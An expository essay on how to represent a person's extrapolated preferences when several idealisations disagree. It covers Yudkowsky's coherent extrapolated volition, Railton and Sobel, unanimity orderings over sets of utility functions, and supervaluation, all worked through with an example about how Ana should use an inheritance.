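# Representing indeterminate extrapolated preferences with sets and imprecise orderings

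## What extrapolated preferences are and why they can lack a single answer

A person's extrapolated preferences are those they would have after some specified improvement in their information, reasoning or history. Each such improvement is called an idealisation. Examples include learning every relevant fact, reflecting for ten more years, or growing up in different surroundings. Philosophers have used extrapolated preferences to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed them as a guide for machines that act on people's behalf. Both uses face the difficulty that several idealisations may have equally good claims to represent the person but lead to different preferences.

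### From a mistaken guess to an ideal adviser

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their "volition". The extrapolation here is small. We imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is but is otherwise the same, and use his choice as the guide.

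Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and considers what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Correcting one belief is no longer enough, because Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks different "Everett branches" of Fred would probably write different AIs. These branches are the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics posits. Even so, some of the present Fred's wishes are already relevant. Although he may not know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine that covers the solar system with them.

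Philosophers came to idealisation through the theory of well-being, as Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The simplest view is that something is good for me exactly when I desire it. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug and does not know its long-term effects. Theorists therefore ask what I would desire if I had full information about the thing and its consequences. They then have to add that I know about all the lives open to me, can understand that information, have experienced those lives, and am instrumentally rational, meaning competent at choosing means to my ends. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who relied on people acquainted with two options to judge between them, and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi among its later defenders.

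A fully informed person, however, has different needs from the real one. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, while a fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) deals with this by making the informed self an adviser. A+ is a person A who has been given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental rationality. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but on balance would want Lonnie to want them.

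Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies a similar idea to the whole of humanity. A powerful AI would act on the wishes that people would largely share if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure for finding out what sort of AI or institution humanity would want, which might not be CEV. Disagreement between people is an obvious obstacle, but crazy88 and a co-author point out in a LessWrong essay that extrapolating humanity's wishes may first require extrapolating each individual's, and that problems can arise at that step.

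### Rankings and utility functions

Railton treats the views of A+ as a ranking of what is better or worse for A. Such a ranking is a preference ordering. It is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x ranks at least as high as z. A transitive ranking can still be incomplete, with two options left unranked relative to each other. This differs from a tie, in which the two options are ranked as equally good.

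A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. Any two numbers can be compared, so a single utility function always yields a complete and transitive ranking. It cannot represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Suppose Ana has inherited some money and could use it in five ways. Three idealisations would each acquaint her with things her actual life left out: a childhood in a city, a childhood on a farm, and years spent studying moral philosophy. The three resulting Anas would value the options as follows, with leaving the money in the bank set at zero.

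| Use of the inheritance | City childhood | Farm childhood | Years of moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Music school | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| Wetland | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Speculation | −5 | −3 | −6 |
| Leaving it in the bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a utility function that gives a complete ranking. The Ana who grew up in a city ranks the music school first, the Ana who grew up on a farm ranks the wetland first, and the Ana who studied philosophy ranks the hospital first.

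### How one person comes to have several answers

Part of the trouble is that the conditional "if Ana had grown up differently" doesn't specify a single childhood. She could have grown up in the city or on the farm, with many possible schools, friends and accidents in either place. A common way to evaluate such a conditional is to look at the possible histories most similar to the actual one, but several histories can be equally similar, and there is more than one way to measure similarity. A theorist can always add detail until only one history fits, but that detail would be the theorist's choice rather than Ana's. Even if everyone agreed on the same crash course for Fred, chance events along the way could still change what he ends up wanting.

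The order in which a person learns things can also affect what they end up wanting. Railton recognizes this threat and distinguishes it from ties in a footnote. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, A's good is "just pluralistic" and there is no problem. A "more serious question" is whether the description of A+ is definite enough to fix what A+ wants. Part of Railton's answer is that we can usually tell how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, as with Lonnie and the milk, and that many such changes might together lead from A to A+. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

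The effects of order can sometimes be cancelled. Sobel compares idealisation to a test of which ice cream a person likes best, in which the taster cleanses the palate between flavours and the organisers vary the sequence so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. This works because a palate recovers in minutes, but attachments formed in one career can carry over into the next. If Ana spends her twenties as a musician in an orchestra and her thirties as a nurse on a hospital ward, she brings a musician's attachments to the ward. Had she done the two in reverse, she would have brought a nurse's attachments to the orchestra. She has both experiences either way, but she might end up with different preferences depending on which came first.

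An idealisation also has to resolve conflicts among a person's own values, some of which are easy. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that this is to protect other people, but is actually moved by hatred, which he does not regard as a reason to kill. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the wish, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. In other conflicts, it is less obvious which value should give way. Shemmer describes a person whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, though another self with the same information could have remained unconverted, and neither would have made a mistake. Shemmer also notes that an adviser like A+ has to adjust his own wants to suit A's position, and that Railton gives no standard for doing so. Someone with a trained palate may want fine wine for himself but not for his untrained counterpart. Explaining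 this by saying that the counterpart would not enjoy it enough to justify the price already relies on a notion of what is good for the counterpart.

The arguments for multiplicity do not prove that well-chosen idealisations diverge. Railton observes that people who come to share more beliefs tend to come to share more desires, and suggests that a complete set of beliefs might therefore largely determine a complete set of desires. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different results or to essentially the same one. Nobody has ever been fully informed, so we cannot test this directly. But the arguments do show that the definition of extrapolated preferences does not guarantee convergence, and that convergence would be a substantive discovery about a person.

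### Sobel's "too many voices"

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. Of his objections, the one known as "too many voices" bears most directly on multiplicity. As crazy88 and a co-author present it, a person's evaluative outlook changes over time, so the outlook of the person's idealised version changes too. The result is a series of advisers, one for each moment, who may give conflicting advice.

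Related objections in the paper concern how an adviser could become informed. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, considers three kinds of adviser. An adviser who has not lived a given life may lack information that only living it provides. One who lives many lives in sequence comes to each new life already shaped by the earlier ones. One who forgets each life before beginning the next avoids that problem, but on Sobel's view still fails, because when the memories return, the adviser may recall a life from an outlook so unlike the one they had while living it that the memory is a poor basis for judgment. gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, and that no ethical system could meet that standard. This reply is fair if there is a correct verdict for the adviser to approximate, but it does not help when two advisers have made no error and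 still disagree.

In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author consider three ways to get a single answer from the advisers. One could privilege the adviser from a particular moment, but the choice of moment looks arbitrary. One could combine all the advisers' views, but that requires a way to weigh one adviser's strength of preference against another's, and it is no clearer how to do this between versions of one person than between different people. Or one could claim that the advisers will agree, but that would need its own argument. The two writers favour a form of combination in which simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, vote and trade in a parliament. They think this may be good enough for a machine that needs a reasonably accurate idea of what someone values, though perhaps not as a definition of a person's good. They concede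 that a great deal may depend on which versions are included. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive that person insane, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad".

### Indeterminacy, uncertainty and the set-valued proposal

The spread of answers can reflect indeterminacy as well as uncertainty. Uncertainty is ignorance of an answer that exists. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that observers may be unable to tell whether the informed David would want him to go, although the informed David could tell. If so, there is an answer that the observers lack. Indeterminacy is the absence of any fact about which of several answers is right. Suppose the Ana raised in the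 city and the Ana raised on the farm have equally good claims to speak for her. A perfect simulation of both childhoods would reveal what each Ana prefers, but neither it nor any further evidence would settle which of them is right about the music school and the wetland. The distinction matters especially for full-information theories because, as Sobel (2009) stresses, informed desires on these theories make things good for a person and do not merely detect what was already good. Sobel discusses the philosopher David Enoch's point that we have reason to keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever a well-kept watch showed, and two well-kept watches differed, there would be no further fact about the time to find out.

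Shemmer holds that any acceptable version of Railton's theory must give a determinate account of a person's well-being. One can also drop that requirement. In a comment on gwern's reconstruction, a reader called torekp suggests that if some of a person's well-informed selves would recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable for that person. In torekp's analogy, a good account of someone's well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of "bald" should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs.

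The set-valued approach keeps the rankings of all admissible idealisations instead of selecting one or blending them. An idealisation is admissible if it has as good a claim as any other to represent the person. Which idealisations meet that condition is disputed, but suppose that Ana's three do. All three Anas rank the hospital above leaving the money in the bank, and all three rank speculation last, but they disagree about how the hospital compares with the music school. The approach therefore counts the hospital as better than the bank and leaves the hospital and the music school unranked relative to each other. Someone acting for Ana would rely only on the comparisons that all the admissible rankings share.

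## Sets of utility functions and the ranking they share

The set-valued approach collects the utility functions of all the admissible idealisations in a representing set, U. Each idealisation contributes one function, or several if it leaves some of the person's preferences open. The unanimity ordering is the ranking that all members of U share, so it places an option x at least as high as an option y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. If some members of U give x the higher value and others give y the higher value, the ordering leaves the two unranked. x and y tie only if their values are equal on every member.

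### Ana's ten comparisons

In Ana's case, U has three members, the utility functions of the city, farm and philosopher Anas. A list such as (6, 2, 4) for the hospital gives an option's values in that order. The five options make ten pairs, and the table shows how much more each Ana values the first option in a pair than the second.

| Pair | City | Farm | Philosophy | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
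| Hospital, bank | +6 | +2 | +4 | Hospital higher |
| Wetland, bank | +1 | +7 | +3 | Wetland higher |
| Hospital, speculation | +11 | +5 | +10 | Hospital higher |
| Music school, speculation | +13 | +4 | +5 | Music school higher |
| Wetland, speculation | +6 | +10 | +9 | Wetland higher |
| Bank, speculation | +5 | +3 | +6 | Bank higher |
| Hospital, music school | −2 | +1 | +5 | None |
| Hospital, wetland | +5 | −5 | +1 | None |
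| Music school, wetland | +7 | −6 | −4 | None |
| Music school, bank | +8 | +1 | −1 | None |

The ordering ranks a pair when all three signs match, as they do for six pairs. The hospital and the wetland rank above the bank, and the other four options all rank above speculation. These six comparisons are Ana's shared core. The remaining four pairs are unranked.

The unanimity ordering is transitive. If every function in U assigns x at least as much utility as y, and y at least as much as z, then every function assigns x at least as much as z. But the ordering is incomplete if two functions in U rank a pair of options in opposite ways.

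An unranked pair cannot be treated as a tie. The music school is unranked relative to both the hospital and the bank, yet the hospital ranks above the bank. If the music school tied with both, the hospital and the bank would have to tie with each other. Half a point would also break a tie, but a music school worth half a point more to every Ana, with values (8.5, 1.5, −0.5), ranks above the original school and is still unranked relative to the bank.

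Removing a member from U can only add rankings, and here each removal adds some. Without the city Ana, the hospital and the wetland would both rank above the music school. Without the farm Ana, the hospital would rank above the wetland. Without the philosopher Ana, the music school would rank above leaving the money in the bank, because only she prefers the latter.

### From sure options to lotteries

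So far, only the order of the numbers in each column has mattered. If the city Ana valued the music school at 800 instead of 8, all ten verdicts would be the same. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, starts instead from a ranking and collects every utility function that respects it. With finitely many options, these functions all agree on exactly the comparisons in the original ranking. Any transitive ranking of finitely many options, however incomplete, is therefore the unanimity ordering of some set of utility functions.

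The sizes of the utilities begin to matter when the options include lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. A lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The unanimity ordering ranks a lottery p at least as high as a lottery q if and only if p has at least as much expected utility as q under every u in U.

Suppose Ana could give the money to a trust that would build the music school with probability p and the hospital otherwise. The city and farm Anas prefer both buildings to the bank, so they prefer the trust to the bank whatever p is. The philosopher Ana values the trust at −p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 5p, which is positive when p is below 0.8. So the trust ranks above the bank at p = 0.7, but the two are unranked at p = 0.9. If the philosopher Ana valued the hospital at 1 instead of 4, the cut-off would be 0.5, but none of the ten comparisons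 between sure options would change.

Stochastic dominance, familiar from finance, is an example of a unanimity ordering over lotteries. One lottery over sums of money first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as good a chance of getting more than that sum, and for some sum a better chance. Quah and Tang (2026) explain in *Revealed Convex Preference* that this amounts to unanimity among all utility functions that increase with money. If U contains only those that are also concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, the result is second-order stochastic dominance. This ranks a sure 50 dollars above an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars. First-order dominance leaves that pair unranked, because the gamble has higher expected utility under some increasing utility functions.

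### What happens without completeness

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a single utility function can represent a person's ranking of lotteries. In a common modern form, their theorem assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive and that it satisfies two further axioms:

- Independence: p ranks at least as high as q if and only if an α chance of p and a 1 − α chance of r ranks at least as high as an α chance of q and a 1 − α chance of r, for any lottery r and any α strictly between 0 and 1.
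- Continuity: if every mixture of x and y that gives x some positive probability is better than z, then y itself is at least as good as z. The same holds with "better" and "good" replaced by "worse" and "bad".

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" that treating the completeness axiom as valid was appropriate. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of behaviour, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

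Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped the axiom but still represented preferences with a single utility function. If p is better than q, p has the higher expected utility, but p may also have the higher expected utility when the person's preferences leave the two unranked. Adding up Ana's three columns gives such a function, with the hospital at 12, the wetland at 11, the music school at 8, the bank at 0 and speculation at −14. It respects all six shared rankings but also orders the four pairs that her idealisations leave open, so someone who knew only the totals could not tell which rankings were shared.

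In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, as three do in Ana's case, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.

In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok kept transitivity and independence, dropped completeness, and required the ranking to be closed. This is a form of continuity: if each lottery in one sequence ranks at least as high as its counterpart in another, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p ranks at least as high as q. They proved that a ranking meets these conditions if and only if it is the unanimity ordering of some set of utility functions. If the ranking is also complete, a single function is enough.

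An example shows why a unanimity ordering satisfies independence. Suppose Ana compares the hospital with the bank, whose values differ by (6, 2, 4). If each option now carries a one-half chance of getting the wetland instead, the wetland contributes equally to both sides, and the differences shrink to (3, 1, 2). They are all still positive, so the ranking doesn't change.

The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok covers a well-behaved space of possible outcomes, and later authors asked how far it extends. According to Danan's *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022), transitivity, independence and continuity guarantee a representing set when there are finitely many outcomes, but are generally insufficient when there are infinitely many. McCarthy and colleagues study the question using mixture spaces, which are collections of objects that can be combined in any proportion, such as lotteries or drinks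 made from coffee, milk and sugar. They prove that the axioms suffice if the space has countable dimension, meaning that its independent directions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every mixture space of uncountable dimension has a ranking that satisfies the axioms but has no representing set of the required kind.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, addressed a case that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open, in which each lottery has only finitely many possible results. Even with a strong continuity condition, a representing set is guaranteed only if the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The cases without a representing set are mathematically elaborate and do not affect Ana, whose lotteries form a four-dimensional space (five probabilities that must add up to 1).

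These limits matter less for extrapolated preferences than in economics. Economists start from a person's ranking and ask whether a suitable set of utility functions exists, whereas a theorist of extrapolated preferences already has the set from the idealisations. The ranking that this set produces always satisfies transitivity and independence, and the theorems show that little else constrains it. With finitely many outcomes, any ranking of lotteries that satisfies the axioms could be the shared ranking of some set of idealisations.

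### When one idealisation is indifferent

At p = 0.8, the philosopher Ana is indifferent between the trust and the bank, while the other two Anas prefer the trust. The unanimity ordering ranks the trust above the bank, because every Ana values it at least as highly and two value it more. But the trust is not determinately better, because that would require every admissible idealisation to value it more. Among Ana's five sure options, being ranked higher and being determinately better coincide, since none of the Anas is indifferent between any two of them.

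Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, gives axioms for the stricter notion. In this representation, p is better than q only if its expected utility is higher on every member of the set, and they are equally good only if their expected utilities are equal on every member. One attraction is that someone who follows a single member of the set will never choose an option that the shared ranking places below another available one. Such a choice is possible on the 2004 approach, where the philosopher Ana might choose the bank when the trust with p = 0.8 was available.

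Evren concedes that the stricter notion also has a drawback. It leaves the trust and the bank unranked at p = 0.8, even though two of the Anas prefer the trust and the third is indifferent. One cannot simply combine the two approaches either. Evren proves that if a finite set represents a ranking in the 2004 sense, and every member also assigns higher expected utility to the higher-ranked lottery whenever one ranks above another, then the ranking must be complete or contain no strict preferences.

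### Different sets with the same shared ranking

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. Rescaling or shifting any member of U therefore leaves the unanimity ordering unchanged. For this reason, Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, treat two sets as equivalent when their members differ only in these ways.

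This removes one difficulty in combining several advisers' views, which was how to compare the strength of their preferences. When the three Anas' values are added up, the hospital comes first with 12 and the wetland second with 11. If the farm Ana's numbers are all doubled, the hospital's total becomes 14 and the wetland's 18, so the wetland comes first. Her preferences have not changed, because the new numbers represent the same ranking of lotteries. The totals therefore mean little without a common scale. The unanimity ordering needs no such scale and stays the same when her numbers are doubled.

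Adding a weighted average of existing members also leaves the shared ranking unchanged. If two utility functions both assign x at least as much utility as y, so does any weighted average of them. Suppose a theorist adds a fourth Ana whose values lie halfway between those of the city Ana and the farm Ana. She values the hospital at 4, the music school at 4.5, the wetland at 4, speculation at −4 and the bank at 0. She agrees with all six shared rankings because the city Ana and the farm Ana both do. The other four pairs remain unranked because the original three Anas are still in the set and still disagree about them. For this reason, many economists, including Kurata and Nakamura, assume that U contains all the weighted averages of its members.

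Replacing the original members with their average would be a different step. A set containing only the fourth Ana would rank the music school first and the hospital and the wetland as tied, although none of the three original Anas considers them equally good.

Rescaling, shifting and averaging account for nearly all the ways in which two sets of utility functions can share a ranking of lotteries. Leonetti and, in a more general setting, McCarthy and colleagues prove that two sets yield the same ranking if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone. This cone contains every function formed by multiplying functions in the set by non-negative numbers, adding the results together and adding any constant, as well as every function that these sums approach as a limit. For a single non-constant utility function, this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that the function is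 unique up to rescaling and shifting.

To remove the arbitrary scales, Evren describes picking two lotteries, one better than the other on every member of the set, and rescaling each member so that the better lottery has utility 1 and the worse has utility 0. In Ana's case, the hospital and the bank would work. Dividing each column by its value for the hospital gives the music school values of about 1.33, 0.5 and −0.25. In Evren's representation, two closed sets normalised in this way yield the same ranking exactly when they have the same averages, again including limits. The choice of the hospital and the bank is only a convention, so the hospital's utility of 1 in every column does not mean that it matters equally to all three Anas.

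The uniqueness result also limits what one can learn from a shared ranking. Someone who knew exactly how Ana's idealisations jointly ranked every lottery could work out the cone, but not how many idealisations there were. Adding ten more childhoods in the city that led to the same values as the first would not change the ranking. The unanimity ordering therefore differs from a vote among simulated versions of a person, where a view gains influence by being common. Its weakness is that one unusual member can prevent a ranking that every other member supports.

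### Incomplete tastes and incomplete beliefs

Ana's ranking is incomplete because her idealisations value outcomes differently. A ranking can also be incomplete because the available evidence does not settle how likely the outcomes are. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call these two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in tastes" and "indecisiveness in beliefs". The usual model of incomplete beliefs has a single utility function and a set of probability distributions. It ranks x at least as high as y when x has at least as much expected utility under every distribution in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) credits this rule to the economist Truman Bewley.

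Suppose a developer offers to build the hospital with Ana's money if the town grants a permit. If the town refuses, the outcome will be as bad as speculation. The value of this venture depends on the chance of a permit:

| Chance of a permit | City | Farm | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1 |

If everyone knows the chance is 0.5, the city Ana prefers the venture to the bank and the other two prefer the bank, so the pair is unranked because of incomplete tastes. Now suppose only the philosopher Ana's values count, but the evidence supports any chance from 0.5 to 0.7. Her expected utility for the venture then ranges from −1 to 1, and the pair is unranked because of incomplete beliefs.

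The two kinds of incompleteness can occur together. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, characterises rankings that allow for several probability distributions as well as several utility functions. In the simplest version, every distribution is paired with every utility function, so the venture would rank above the bank only if it did so for each of the three Anas at every chance of a permit that the evidence supports.

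The distinction affects which comparisons more evidence can settle. If new evidence put the chance of a permit at 0.7, the venture would rank above the bank on all three idealisations. But no evidence about permits could settle how the hospital ranks against the music school, because both outcomes are certain and the Anas disagree about their value.

Incomplete tastes are compatible with either ignorance or indeterminacy. Quah and Tang, following Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, describe the set as containing the utility functions that a person considers plausible candidates for her own preferences, and describe her as behaving as if she were uncertain which one to rely on. But the same set could equally represent several candidates, none of which is the right one. The unanimity ordering is the same in both cases, so the mathematics does not distinguish them.

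### Why ranges of values are not enough

An apparently simpler method records only the lowest and highest value of each option. For Ana, the hospital ranges from 2 to 6, the music school from −1 to 8, the wetland from 1 to 7 and speculation from −6 to −3, while the bank stays at 0. One option then ranks above another if its lowest value is at least as high as the other's highest. For Ana's five options, this rule gives the same six rankings as the unanimity ordering.

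The rule fails when the options are closely related. Suppose a donor offers the hospital better equipment, which would raise its value by 1 on every idealisation. The new values are (7, 3, 5), and their range of 3 to 7 overlaps the old range of 2 to 6. The rule therefore doesn't rank the improved hospital against the original, even though all three Anas prefer the improved one. The ranges would overlap for any uniform improvement of less than 4 points.

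Ranges lose this information because they do not record which values belong to the same idealisation. The overlap matters only if someone might value the original hospital at 6 and the improved one at 3. The 6 comes from the city Ana and the 3 from the farm Ana, and neither holds both values. For sure options, using ranges amounts to adding to U every utility function whose values fall within them, even those that no admissible idealisation would produce. This would be reasonable only if we could learn nothing about an idealisation's value for one option from its value for another.

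Ranges also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each utility function. Adding 10 to all of the farm Ana's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but the hospital's range becomes 4 to 12 and the bank's becomes 0 to 10. These ranges overlap, so the rule no longer ranks the hospital above the bank.

With lotteries, the rule violates independence. It ranks the hospital above the bank on the original numbers, but this ranking can disappear when each is mixed with the same chance of getting the music school instead. At a chance of one half, the hospital mixture has values (7, 1.5, 1.5) and the bank mixture has values (4, 0.5, −0.5). Their ranges, 1.5 to 7 and −0.5 to 4, overlap, so the rule no longer ranks them. This happens whenever the chance of the music school exceeds two in nine. Evren finds a similar failure in a 2008 model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which represents preferences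 with utility intervals. There, a preference between two lotteries typically disappears when both are mixed with a large enough chance of a third. The unanimity ordering compares the mixtures separately for each Ana, so it still ranks the hospital mixture higher, by 3, 1 and 2 at a chance of one half.

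## Supervaluation: what is true on every admissible idealisation

Supervaluation is a theory of truth for sentences that contain vague words. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making those words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise indeterminate. For extrapolated preferences, each admissible idealisation is one way of making "what Ana would prefer" precise. "Ana would prefer the hospital to the bank" is then true, because all three Anas prefer it. "Ana would prefer speculation to the bank" is false. "Ana would prefer the hospital to the wetland" is indeterminate, because the city and philosopher Anas prefer the hospital and the farm Ana prefers the wetland.

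### Fine's account of vagueness

Kit Fine gave the theory its best-known defence in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red, which is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indeterminate. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no acceptable boundary between the two colours would put the blob on both sides. "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, because someone could draw the boundaries of both words to include it. Both sentences join two indeterminate parts, but only one is false, so the status of the parts doesn't settle the status of the whole. Fine therefore makes all the vague words precise together, in every acceptable combination, and checks whether the whole sentence is true in each one.

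On this account, "the blob is red or it is not red" is true although neither half is true. Sentences that begin with "some" can behave the same way. On every precise definition of "bald", there is some number of hairs at which a man is bald but would not be with one more. That number differs between definitions, so it is true that some number is the cutoff, but not true of any particular number that it is the cutoff.

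Fine describes vagueness as "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". An ambiguous sentence is like several finished pictures laid on top of one another, while a vague one is like an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. Ana's three idealisations look more like the finished pictures, since each is a separate life with its own preferences. This makes little difference to the theory, because Fine counts an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true on all its meanings, which is the same test he applies to vague sentences.

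### What this adds to an incomplete ordering

The unanimity ordering compares options two at a time. Supervaluation also gives a verdict on sentences that combine several comparisons:

| Claim | City | Farm | Philosophy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital is best | False | False | True | Indeterminate |
| The music school is best | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| The wetland is best | False | True | False | Indeterminate |
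| The bank is best | False | False | False | False |
| Some option is best | True | True | True | True |
| If the music school is better than the hospital, it is also better than the wetland | True | True | True | True |

"Some option is best" is true on every idealisation, although no single option is best on all of them. The conditional in the last row is true because the only Ana who prefers the music school to the hospital, the city Ana, also prefers it to the wetland. Neither claim appears in a list of the pairs on which the three Anas agree.

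Supervaluation also gives a different account of the unranked pairs. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, explain that economists usually take a gap in an ordering to mean that every comparison between the two options is false. On that reading, if the hospital and the wetland are unranked, it is false that the hospital is better, that the wetland is better, and that they are equally good. On the supervaluation reading, it is true that one of them is better, since none of the Anas is indifferent between them, but it is indeterminate which.

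The economist Amartya Sen proposed that one distribution of income is more unequal than another if every reasonable measure of inequality ranks it so. Piggins and Salles point out that this is nearly supervaluation. Sen would only have to add that a distribution is *not* more unequal than another exactly when every reasonable measure agrees that it is not. Where the measures conflict, the comparison would then be indeterminate instead of false.

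The distinction matters if an idealised person has gaps in her own preferences. Suppose each of the three Anas compared two designs for the hospital and neither preferred one nor thought them equally good. Each Ana would then contribute several functions to the representing set, and the unanimity ordering would leave the designs unranked, just as it does the hospital and the wetland. But the Anas disagree about the hospital and the wetland, whereas they agree that neither design is better. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of which utility functions come from which idealisation.

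The theory has drawbacks. In classical logic, if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" is a logical truth. This fails once the language contains the word "determinately". If "the music school is better than the hospital" is true on every idealisation, it is determinately true. But the conditional "if the music school is better, it is determinately better" is false on the city idealisation, where the music school is better but not determinately so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* lists other familiar forms of argument that supervaluationists have to give up, including proof by contradiction. It also reports the complaint that supervaluationists aren't being honest when they assert that there is a last day of childhood and then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold. Someone acting for Ana might similarly complain that it doesn't help to know some option is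 best if nobody can say which. This describes the agent's position fairly, but it doesn't show that the claim that some option is best is untrue, and that claim still rules out the bank and speculation.

Fine later replaced supervaluation with a theory in which vagueness concerns a range of cases, never a single case. That change may matter less for Ana, because her indeterminacy comes from three rival idealisations and could affect a single pair of options.

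### Broome's case for vagueness

Philosophers disagree about whether hard comparisons are indeterminate. John Broome thinks they are, and that the indeterminacy is ordinary vagueness. His original argument, from 1997, uses a series of gradually improving options. In Ana's case, these could be wetlands ranging from badly polluted to magnificent, each differing in value from her original wetland by an amount k that is the same on every idealisation. The wetland's values are then (1 + k, 7 + k, 3 + k), and the hospital's remain (6, 2, 4). All three Anas prefer the wetland if k is above 5 and the hospital if k is below −5, but they disagree in between.

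Suppose that for some wetlands in the middle it is false that either option is better. As we move down from the magnificent wetlands towards these, "better than the hospital" seems to have no sharp cut-off. So for some wetlands just above the middle, it should be neither true nor false that the wetland is better. But it is false that the hospital is better than any of these, since it isn't better even than the poorer wetlands in the middle. Broome's collapsing principle says that if "y is better than x" is false and "x is better than y" is not false, then x is better. By this principle the borderline wetlands are better than the hospital, so they are not borderline. A blurred boundary therefore cannot exist next to a zone where both claims are false. Broome keeps the blurred boundary and concludes that the whole middle zone is vague.

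Broome has since conceded that the collapsing principle has exceptions. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is definitely not. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

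Broome calls Elson's example highly contrived, but Ana's case contains one with the same structure. At p = 0.8, the trust that would build either the music school or the hospital is better than the bank for the city and farm Anas, and equally good for the philosopher Ana. Since the trust is better on two idealisations and the bank is better on none, the principle implies that the trust is determinately better. It is not, because the philosopher Ana ranks them equally. Other philosophers have proposed a weaker principle, which implies only that x is better than y or equally good, and the trust satisfies it. But this principle holds automatically when every admissible ranking is complete, as Ana's are. Someone who thinks that two options can be comparable without either being at least as good as the other has no reason to accept it.

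Broome now relies more on an argument about choice. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Ana's options can raise the same puzzle. On Monday, someone acting for her chooses the music school over the hospital. On Tuesday, before any building has begun, that person accepts an offer to put the money back in the bank. Neither choice was determinately worse than its alternative. Yet the money is now in the bank when it could have funded the hospital, which is determinately better.

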